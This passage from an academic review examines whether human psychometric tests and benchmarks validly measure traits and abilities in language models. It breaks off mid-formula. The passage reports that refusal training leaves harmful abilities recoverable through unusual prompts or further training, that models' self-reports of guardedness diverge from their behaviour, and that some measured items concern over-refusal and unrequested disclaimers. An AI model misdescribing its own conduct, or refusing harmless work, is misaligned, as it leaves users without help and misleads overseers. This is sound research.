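The broadest evidence comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each respondent, they averaged the raw answers to the ordinary items and to the reversed items separately. People who say they worry a lot tend to deny that they keep their cool, so the two averages should correlate negatively. In people they did, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. In models the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81, meaning that a model that chose high numbers for one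 kind of item also tended to choose them for the other.

We can estimate how much this bias matters from the correlation between answers to ordinary and reversed items. Let t be a respondent's trait level, measured from the middle of the scale, and b a bias towards high or low numbers. The average raw answer is then 3 + t + b on ordinary items and 3 − t + b on reversed ones. If t and b are independent, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of t, so it is positive when the bias varies more than the trait. With enough items for the noise to cancel out, the bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents, where r is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, r was 0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounted for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of those between people. Across all five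 traits, the shares were 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, which doesn't fit the explanation that developers have trained models to be agreeable. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, and the correlations stayed positive when they were excluded. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, though their typical bias on openness and extraversion was still about twice that of people. Ten is a small sample, so it is uncertain how quickly the problem shrinks as models improve.

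Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias can make a bad test look good. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers appeared more consistent when there were fewer reversed items (a correlation of −0.95). Psychologists often measure how well the items in a scale agree with Cronbach's alpha, and they usually accept a value above about 0.7. The models' answers reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but the agreement almost disappeared on balanced scales. Some of the tasks involved gambling, where a model that always picks the option labelled B will appear risk-seeking whenever B is the risky option.

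The percentages for bias reflect only differences between models. If every company trained its models to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain none of those differences, even though every model had it. That probably didn't happen here, because the models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the middle of the scale. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

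### Comparing the structure of the answers

Another way to test invariance is to compare the loadings estimated in people with those estimated in a model. Sühr and colleagues do this for the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should depend on openness. In 470 people, its loading on openness was 0.60 and its next highest loading was 0.22. When they gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the item depended on neuroticism almost as much as on openness, with loadings of 0.24 and 0.25. Squaring the openness loadings shows that openness accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's.

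Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared how people and GPT models answered two whole questionnaires. They collected answers from 365 people in Britain and about 400 sets of answers from each of three models. One questionnaire has 60 items on six traits, including honesty-humility. The other measures dark traits, with items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". On the first questionnaire, the expected six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the analysis reached no solution. The third model gave the same answer to some items every time, so its answers could not be analysed this way. In an analysis that did not specify the factors in advance, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored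 items, which means it grouped items by how they were scored rather than by what they were about.

Peereboom and colleagues also show what they would have reported from the total scores alone. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting its way, which sounds like a reason not to release it to the public. But its scores on both traits correlated at about +0.4 with its scores on honesty-humility, whereas in people the correlations were −0.33 and −0.37. Taken at face value, this would mean that GPT-3.5 becomes more sadistic as it becomes more humble, which is hard to believe. GPT-4's correlations were weakly negative, so researchers who analysed only the total scores might have counted them as evidence that the questionnaires work for GPT-4.

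Neither research team could test for metric or scalar invariance. Those tests require the basic structure to fit in each group first, which is called configural invariance, and the models failed at that stage.

### Is a model one respondent or many?

These comparisons make the questionable assumption that a single model is a population and each run is a different member of it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) objects to analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. If GPT-4 is more like one respondent, giving it a questionnaire 100 times is like giving one person the same questionnaire 100 times. That person's answers would vary with mood and carelessness, and there is no reason to expect the five factors that distinguish people from each other to appear in that variation. The loading of 0.25 would then be little evidence of whether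 the item works for models. Sühr and colleagues admit that the population view is disputable, and say they used it partly because nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be.

Peereboom and colleagues reply that even if a model is an individual, its honesty and dark traits should be related in the direction that theory predicts. This doesn't follow, because a pattern that holds between people can be reversed within a person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. The strange correlations in GPT-3.5 are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

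Treating each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues do, avoids this problem but creates others. Fifty-six models is a small sample for studying individual differences, and many of them are closely related, such as the larger and smaller versions that a company releases together, so they aren't independent. Even so, this design is better for testing whether a questionnaire can distinguish one model from another. The correlations between ordinary and reversed items are the strongest evidence in this literature that it usually can't.

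Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal texts will raise a model's overall score, but nobody would say that this training had made the model more intelligent in general. The same overall score can therefore mean different things for a model with this training and one without it.

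### Inner life and good manners

If the questionnaires aren't measuring the traits they name, the answers may still have something in common. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy and mindfulness to values and well-being. They scored each model on each questionnaire, weighting the items by how strongly they reflected what that questionnaire's items mainly had in common. The combination of the 45 scores that captured the most variance accounted for 47.1% of it, and the next component accounted for 12.0%.

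The researchers called it the Pinocchio dimension, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy, because it seems to reflect how readily a model claims human experience. Models that tended to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, such as grief or dizziness, were at one end. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro was at the other, but the ordinary GPT-5.4 was near the middle, so a model's position couldn't be reliably predicted from the company that made it.

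To check this interpretation, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Plisiecki and colleagues could match 289 of these items with the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to be positively associated with the component, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23 after adjusting for the other ratings. Items that are socially desirable to agree with had a stronger, negative association (−0.41). So the component seems to contrast models that report an inner life with models that give socially desirable answers.

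However, the six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items in how they related to the component. The 47.1% figure also needs care, because it applies to the questionnaire scores, not the individual answers, and the scoring method had already discarded much of what was distinctive in each questionnaire. A bias towards high numbers, like the one Meyer and colleagues found, probably also contributes to the component. It can't easily explain all of it, because some items, such as those about loneliness, were related to the component in the opposite direction to others.

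A high position on this dimension shows what a model endorses about itself, which its developers may have influenced in training. It is not evidence that the model has feelings. It also suggests why a model can look low in neuroticism, high in emotional control and low in empathy at once. The model may decline to claim any feelings, which counts as a different trait on each questionnaire.

### The evidence that the tests work

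Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics. To get enough variation, they repeated everything under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, such as one of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They then checked whether each trait's scores on the two questionnaires correlated, whether those scores correlated less with scores for other traits, and whether they were related to the other tests as they are in people.

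The test was reliable and valid for some of the models, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) puts the number with high reliability and validity at 8 of the 18. Serapio-García and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, could also adjust a model's personality with adjectives in the prompt, and the change affected how it wrote social media posts. This is better evidence than a high alpha, since a habit of choosing 4 wouldn't change the tone of a post. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that the method lets researchers test how well an AI evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world.

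The result is difficult to interpret because the 1,250 combinations drew on 50 biographies. A model that can answer as each of 50 different people has learned how traits go together in people, which is a real ability and a useful one for a novelist or a researcher trying out a survey. But the scores describe the characters. A good actor could fill in the questionnaire as Hamlet and then as Falstaff, and the answers might have a perfect Big Five structure without telling us anything about the actor. Serapio-García and colleagues partly accept this, since they always call the traits "synthetic".

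Giving models biographies doesn't always produce the human five-factor structure either. In 2023 Sühr and colleagues gave three models 100 biographies and a different Big Five questionnaire, and the five factors didn't appear. They suggest the longer questionnaire may work better, or the models Serapio-García and colleagues tested may have been better at imitating a range of people.

*MindShift* (2025) similarly concludes that the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders, is a valid tool for assessing personality in language models. When the researchers biased the prompt towards a trait, large models' scores moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time, and they moved the other way almost as reliably when the bias was negative. The MMPI's scales for detecting inconsistent answers also identified the models whose results weren't trustworthy,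 and these scales seem worth adopting. But when a model gives gloomy answers after a gloomy prompt, it shows that it understands the items and follows the prompt, which doesn't establish whether it has any personality without such a prompt.

### Whether the answers match what models do

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared their answers with what they did in ordinary tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to the same city. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

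The tests were related to one another as theory predicts. For example, models with higher racism scores also had higher sexism scores. This looks like good convergent evidence by Campbell and Fiske's standard. But the scores didn't match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in the task. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to reject openly sexist statements, but this training has little effect on which adjectives the models choose for a reference letter. Each test had only one matching task, though, so the mismatch may be partly due to the tasks.

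One explanation for these results may be that models can describe themselves accurately, but the human constructs don't cover the ways in which models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this idea with 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. It gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers produced five factors, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors reappeared when the data were split in half, every scale had an alpha of at least 0.93, and none of the factors was equivalent to a Big Five trait.

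Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The human and model ratings agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The tested models' self-descriptions, however, had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded than most.

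Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but even there the models' answers didn't predict how many words they wrote. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is rough, and a moderate correlation is still possible for one or two traits, but the average is more reliable. Contreras's results therefore show that writing a questionnaire for machines is not enough to fix the problem.

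Contreras also found that the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models, but at 0.18 with ratings from people. A developer who used only AI raters to save money would have mistakenly concluded that the scale works.

Other tests built for models avoid self-description. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured cultural values by giving 20 models practical situations with two defensible options and counting how often they chose each kind of option. The models kept roughly the same order when the researchers changed the topic, the role the model played, the language or the randomness of its answers, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This resembles metric invariance without scalar invariance. Someone could say that one model leans further towards secular values than another, but not how secular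 either is. Didenko and colleagues used one format throughout, partly because another research team had found almost no relation (a median rank correlation of 0.04) between models' answers to a human values questionnaire and how the same models completed situations in free text.

### What a failure of invariance means

Human tests often fail these checks too. Peereboom and colleagues note that the structure of answers to personality questionnaires regularly differs between human samples, for example because of culture, and the standard model fitted their own British sample rather poorly. In the 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues, a model with one factor per trait fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, with values of 0.78 and 0.79 on an index where researchers usually want 0.95. If psychologists find that a questionnaire works differently in Japan and Brazil, they still assume that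 people in both countries have personalities, and they reword or drop the items that caused the difference. It would be anthropocentric to demand perfect invariance of machines when human groups don't achieve it.

This objection is right about the standard, but it doesn't make the models' scores valid. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the fit for people rose to 0.90, while the fit for GPT-4 fell to 0.55 or less. Also, when a test doesn't measure the same thing in two countries, the problem usually affects only some of the items, and most still relate to the trait in the expected direction. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the relation between ordinary and reversed items had the opposite sign in models for all five traits, so rewording a few questions could not fix the problem.

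A failure of invariance shows that a model's score doesn't mean what the same score means for a person. We then can't conclude from a high extraversion score that the model is more extraverted than most people, or use research on extraverted people to predict what it will do. But the failure doesn't show why the scores differ in meaning. The items may be unsuitable, the trait may work differently in models, or models may not have it. Sühr and colleagues say that the cause doesn't matter for practical purposes, because the item is useless for measuring a model's personality in any of these cases. The cause does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model has the trait, because a model could have a trait that the test fails to measure.

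Lin therefore asks for more evidence for more ambitious claims. A company that uses a model to sort customer reviews into happy and angry ones needs to know only that the sorting is accurate and consistent. A researcher who says that the model itself is anxious needs evidence that anxiety exists in the model and produces its answers. Someone who uses the model to stand in for human participants must also show that its answers match theirs, and that they still match when the wording changes. Those who claim that the model's internal processes explain human thought need the most evidence. Lin calls a pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological trait a "measurement phantom". One of his examples is moral preferences that often reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

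Lin suggests keeping psychological constructs but developing what he calls computational analogs of them, which play the same role in the theory while allowing for different mechanisms. This is more promising than the advice to stop giving human tests to AI, because those tests have at least exposed the biases that a better instrument must control. But Contreras's results show that an analog would also need to be checked against behaviour from the start.

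Passing the test of invariance wouldn't prove that a model has the trait either. A model that had accurately learned how people fill in questionnaires would reproduce the human loadings and intercepts whether or not it had the trait. There is already a hint of this in Meyer and colleagues' data, where the models' bias was much smaller on personality scales than on measures of attitudes to risk. They suggest this is because the training text contains more about personality questionnaires and how people answer them. If so, models may come to look more human on the Big Five just because it is so well known.

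## From a test score to a capability

As with questionnaires, a model can do well on tests of ability without having the trait. A score records how a model answered certain questions on one occasion, whereas a capability extends to questions that nobody has asked yet. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", it may be able to add, it may have memorized that sum from its training text, or it may have guessed.

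### What a model would do if it tried

On one common philosophical account, a person is able to do something when she would do it if she tried. This explains why a swimmer still has the ability to swim while she is asleep, and why a man may be unable to swim even though a wave has carried him to shore. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted this account to language models.

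Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler rule, which they think AI researchers already follow: a model has an ability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Under this rule, a model that adds well but fails when the prompt is confusing still counts as able to add, as it should. But a model that can't add also counts, because a tester could write "Whatever I ask, output 57" before asking for 23 + 34, and do the same with the right number for every other sum. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that, under some conditions, the model reliably succeeds when it "tries", and copying a number from the prompt doesn't count as trying to add.

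In their sense, a model tries to add if aiming at the sum explains its answer better than aiming at anything else. This doesn't require the model to have a will. One way to check is to alter the question. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. A model following an instruction to output 57 fails the first check, and one picking a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that never carries is still trying to add, even though it gives 55 for 27 + 38.

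Counting only attempts can greatly change a score. Suppose a model gets 100 sums, refuses 60 and answers 38 of the other 40 correctly. Its ordinary score is 38%, but it succeeded in 95% of its attempts. The 95% figure is better evidence of what the model can do, unless it refused the hard sums. Harding and Sharadin are wary of ability claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

The word "reliably" rules out lucky success. A program that picks every word at random will eventually print a correct proof, but it can't do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the requirement exact by requiring a model's probability of solving a given problem to reach a fixed threshold. The threshold matters because researchers often let a model attempt a problem many times. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in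 a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. When a program can check the answers, as it can for some mathematical proofs, the model and the checker together solve the problem quite reliably. But if the model has the same success rate on a medical question, someone who asks it once and can't check the answer has only a 2% chance of getting a correct one.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a few worked examples in the prompt help get a model to try the intended task instead of some other one, and asking it to write out its steps makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Neither gives the model a new ability, because the prompt is part of the conditions under which it tries, and succeeding under one good set of conditions is enough to have the ability. A fair comparison between two models should therefore give each the prompt that suits it best.

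Further training is different because it changes the network itself. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, such as requests to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training mainly makes the model try less often, and that the ability usually survives, since an unusual prompt or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. Their account has trouble with training so perfect that no prompt could make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can write hate speech.

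Philosophers face the same problem with human abilities. Someone with an overwhelming dread of red sweets can't take one from a bowl, although she would take one if she tried. To fix this, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that some action actually open to the person must lead to success if she tried it. Kittle (2023) argues against their version in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. A company deciding whether to release a model should probably assume that the ability is still there, since nobody can test every prompt.

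Tools are part of a model's harness, and treating them as just another condition would credit models with abilities they lack. A model that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers on its own would count as able to if it could do so with a calculator, because one good set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by counting a model with elaborate additions as a new model. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such additions to a notebook that someone reliably consults, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers counted as part of that person's memory. An addition can also hide an ability. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the product can't deliver one, but the model can still write one.

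### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, which also depends on factors such as memory and attention. Millière and Rathkopf define the terms so that they apply to machines as well. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because she panics. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look for cases where good performance hides a lack of competence, but almost never for cases where competence is hidden by poor performance.

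BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but in 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that three shortcuts could explain much of this success. One was to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused enough words from the first. This gives the right answer for "The judge and the lawyer sang" and "The lawyer sang", but the wrong one for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did much worse on sentences the researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

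In a study of grammar, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to reply with 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and models often did better on this measure. A model that gives "has" a higher probability than "have" is sensitive to the rule, even if it can't answer a question about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that the probabilities reflect a model's competence and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. This proposal suits grammar, where the ability shows up in single sentences, better than it suits planning or proof, because a model might give a good proof a high probability without being able to find it.

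### Contamination

A model can also do well on a test by remembering the answers, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training text. For example, a data set from Tübingen lists pairs such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to say which causes the other. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had memorised much of this data set, so its high score was poor evidence that it could work out causes.

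Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers usually can't check whether it contains the test questions. Instead, they can give a model part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest, or they can write new questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, ask how new these questions have to be. Changing the names in a false-belief story probably isn't enough, but nobody has a principled threshold. People also do better on problems that resemble familiar ones, so a model could depend somewhat on past examples and still have an ability.

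Contamination matters only if the claim goes beyond the memorised cases. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who has memorised which vases in a collection are genuine and works for an auctioneer who sells only vases from that collection. He can spot forgeries at that auction house, though not in general. Similarly, a shop's chatbot that gets the same fifty questions every day can do its job from memory.

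### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two forms. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability. In the grammar study, an extra demand of the task interfered with performance. Such demands can also make comparisons with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

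A model may also fail because it doesn't get enough computation. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat an internal calculation as often as the user wants before it produces a word. In an example described by Millière and Rathkopf, this model filled the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't complete the sentence correctly.

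Finally, one process in a model can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks a general ability if it matches human performance by a different method. Suppose a network adds correctly but uses a method no person would. Millière and Rathkopf say it can add, because what matters is whether the method works on new cases. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count as being able to add, and a complete table for ten-digit numbers would be too big to build, like Block's table of conversations.

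Grzankowski and colleagues argue that predicting the next word can itself be a task in logic, as it is when a model has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". They are replying to a claim sometimes used to dismiss a model's abilities, that it only predicts the next word. Describing a person's neurons doesn't show that she isn't reasoning, and anyone who thinks that describing a network's arithmetic shows that the network isn't reasoning needs to explain the difference.

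Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the right standard because it is the only clear case we have. They accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included its physical implementation in people, no experiment could show that a machine had it. Their reply is convincing for addition, where everyone agrees on the right answer, but less so for a trait such as creativity, because a critic may hold that how a work came about is part of what makes it creative.

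### Excusing every failure

Once we allow for auxiliary factors, a charitable researcher can excuse any failure. Some excuses are good. For example, many models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This excuse is testable, because a model that gets the letters one at a time should do better.

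Other excuses are harder to assess. Models that did well on puzzles about letter sequences did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to see analogies, but Webb and colleagues attributed the drop to the counting the altered puzzles require. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) warns that a researcher may take a failure caused by a bad prompt as proof that language models can't do a task, or may spend months improving prompts for a model that really can't do it.

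Someone who excuses every failure on a test cannot also count the successes as evidence of an ability. Suppose a model with the ability would fail the test 10% of the time, and a model without it would fail 80% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that a model has the ability, a failure lowers our confidence to 11% and a success raises it to 82%. Now suppose someone insists that awkward prompts and formats would make even an able model fail 80% of the time. Models with and without the ability would then get the same results equally often, so neither a failure nor a success should change our confidence. Likewise, a critic who attributes every success to memory cannot count the failures as evidence against the ability.

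The best safeguard is for researchers to state in advance what would count against the attribution. They should say which tasks require the ability, how many failures they would accept, and how they will test each excuse for failure. Harding and Sharadin say that the test of whether a model is trying should be pre-registered, meaning published before researchers collect the results. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models didn't offer solutions that bypass ordinary cause and effect in 300 normal trials, but produced them in 80–87% of trials when researchers asked for them directly. This suggests that the models had the ability but didn't use it in the normal trials. However, the researchers added the direct requests afterwards without pre-registering them, and they say that future work should fix the criteria for success beforehand.

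It is also hard to say in advance how much a model may differ from people and still have a capability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. We don't conclude from this that they can't understand questions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, or measuring other creatures against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers can guard against it by giving people the same test and basing the standard on their actual results.

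### Lessons from horses and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't ask them how they reached an answer, so they have had to find other ways to rule out rival explanations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants AI researchers to learn from them. She made the case in a talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”* (2025), and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she again set out six principles for testing machines:

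- Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations.
- Vary the test questions.
- Be curious about the mechanism behind a result.
- Distinguish competence from performance.
- Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected his trainer was signaling to him, but Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the questioner's face was hidden. He had been using slight changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop, and Pfungst couldn't suppress these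 changes in his own face even when he tried.

Removing the trainer was a sensible control, but it ruled out only the explanation people had thought of. Similarly, testing language models on new questions rules out memorised answers but not shortcuts like BERT's.

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him discover the trick by accident and slowly improve, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that the rule allows the higher explanation if we have independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

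The canon is hard to apply to language models because nobody has ranked their processes from low to high. It is unclear whether recall is lower than addition, as critics usually assume, since no human could recall passages from billions of pages, while a few lines of code can add. Instead of the canon, Millière and Rathkopf favor a remark by the philosopher Elliott Sober about the study of animals: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". On this view, researchers should give neither recall nor addition priority, and should look for questions on which the two hypotheses predict different answers.

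Mitchell illustrates how long this can take with research on infants. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden shape that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed it up, and in another a third shape pushed it down. Nearly all the infants reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. In their own version, infants preferred whichever scene had the bouncing, and had no preference when both did. Hamlin, who had led the first study, replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that exchanges like this are rare in AI, where work that repeats or extends earlier findings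 tends to have low status at conferences.

Her own research illustrates the principles about mechanism and competence. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Mitchell's team asked people and three models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve the puzzles and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as numbers, and in one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on the size of those numbers, while o3 stated a wrong rule that happened to produce the right grid. The scores therefore overstated how often the models had found the intended idea. With pictures instead of numbers, the scores could understate it, because models sometimes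 stated the right rule but couldn't work out the size of the grid.

Mitchell acknowledges that a model's stated rule doesn't prove how it reached its answer. But the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, even when the grids were wrong, so the rules were probably related to how the models reached their answers.

Errors are often more informative than successes. A child who says that 27 + 38 is 55 has probably forgotten to carry, whereas one who says 91 may be guessing. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the steps are the same. So it was relying partly on what people usually write, but not on that alone, because hardly anyone could guess an unlikely sentence without decoding some of it. Later reasoning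 models do much better, but the likelihood of the message still affects their accuracy. People also read what they expect, which is why they overlook typing errors, but van Duijn and colleagues consider GPT-4's gap too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task.

### What evidence from inside a model adds

Behaviour alone may not distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answers. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its internal activity, for example by training a small program, called a probe, to read a piece of information from it. Van Duijn and colleagues apply probes to false-belief tests. If a probe can read where Sally thinks her marble is, separately from where it really is, the model's activity contains the distinction the test is about.

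This is weak evidence by itself. The probe, rather than the model, may have learned to work out Sally's belief from the story. Researchers can check by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its success on beliefs shows little about the model. The model may also contain the information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with experiments that changed a network's internal states. The experiments were far more selective than the probes, showing that only a few places held the information in a form that affected the answer.

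Such interventions are therefore better evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example. If researchers change a model's internal representation of "these" from plural to singular, and this makes "apple" more likely relative to "apples" as the next word, the model was using that representation. In Sally's case, they could change the encoded belief from the basket to the box and see whether the model's answer about where she will look also changes to the box. But the marble really is in the box, so the model might give the same answer if the change had only destroyed its record of Sally's belief. Changing the belief to a third place, such as a drawer, would be a better test.

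*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that even a successful intervention can't show which of two properties is responsible for a model's behaviour if removing information about either one has the same effect. Interventions also require access to the model's parameters, which companies often keep private, so most of this work uses small models and narrow tasks.

An ability should also cover more than one kind of task, and researchers can check whether a network uses the same parts for each. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence with the right person's name and how it gives the colour of an object from a list. The two tasks shared about 78% of their most important attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Unlike two separate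 scores, this overlap is evidence that one process produced both kinds of success.

The amount of sharing may also help predict where an ability will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models on sums in digits and in words. For each format, the researchers picked out the 1% of units that mattered most. About a quarter of the units picked for digits were also picked for English, compared with about 1% expected by chance. These shared units made up 14.5% of all the units picked for either format. Models with more overlap were better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75), but this figure is rough because there were only 13 models.

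However, two tasks may share parts of a model only because they require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks that both required a yes or no, and notes that the shared parts might handle the answer instead of the evidence. To test this, researchers could use Pfungst's method again by adding a task that requires a yes or no but doesn't need the ability, and checking whether it uses the same parts.

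## Intelligence: definitions for humans and machines, and the general factor

People expect intelligence to show in almost anything someone does, so it is harder to say which tests should count for intelligence than for a narrow ability such as adding numbers. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, so that one definition would cover a person, a crow and a computer program. Others measure how closely a machine matches human abilities.

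### A formula for any agent

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote the result, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula in 2007:

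Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ

- π is the agent's rule for choosing each action, given everything that has happened so far.
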